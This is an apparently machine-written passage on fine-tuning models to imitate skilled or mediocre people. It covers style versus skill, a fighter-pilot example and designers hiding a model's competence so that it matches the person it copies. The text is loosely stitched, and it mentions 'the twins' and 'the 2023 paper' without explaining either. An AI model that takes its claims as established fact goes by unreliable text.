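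Fine-tuning a model on a skilled person's words can make it sound like an expert but make a beginner's mistakes. A model trained on a fighter ace's letters might write confidently about how far ahead of a turning enemy to aim but get the distance wrong. Chess programs that don't search ahead have a related fault when they play a grandmaster's sacrifice and miss the follow-up.

According to the 2023 paper, one developer can quite easily copy the style of another's model if their underlying models are equally capable. Someone copying a skilled person should therefore start with a system that already has the skill, and then add the style. For a pilot, the skill would have to come from practice in a flight simulator, because text alone cannot teach a program to hold an aircraft in a turn.

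Today's models are often more competent than the people they imitate, as when the twins correctly answered questions that their humans couldn't. To copy a mediocre pilot or an ignorant correspondent, the designer has to keep the model from showing skill or knowledge that the person lacks. Judges should therefore test for successes the person could not have had, as well as errors the person would not have made.
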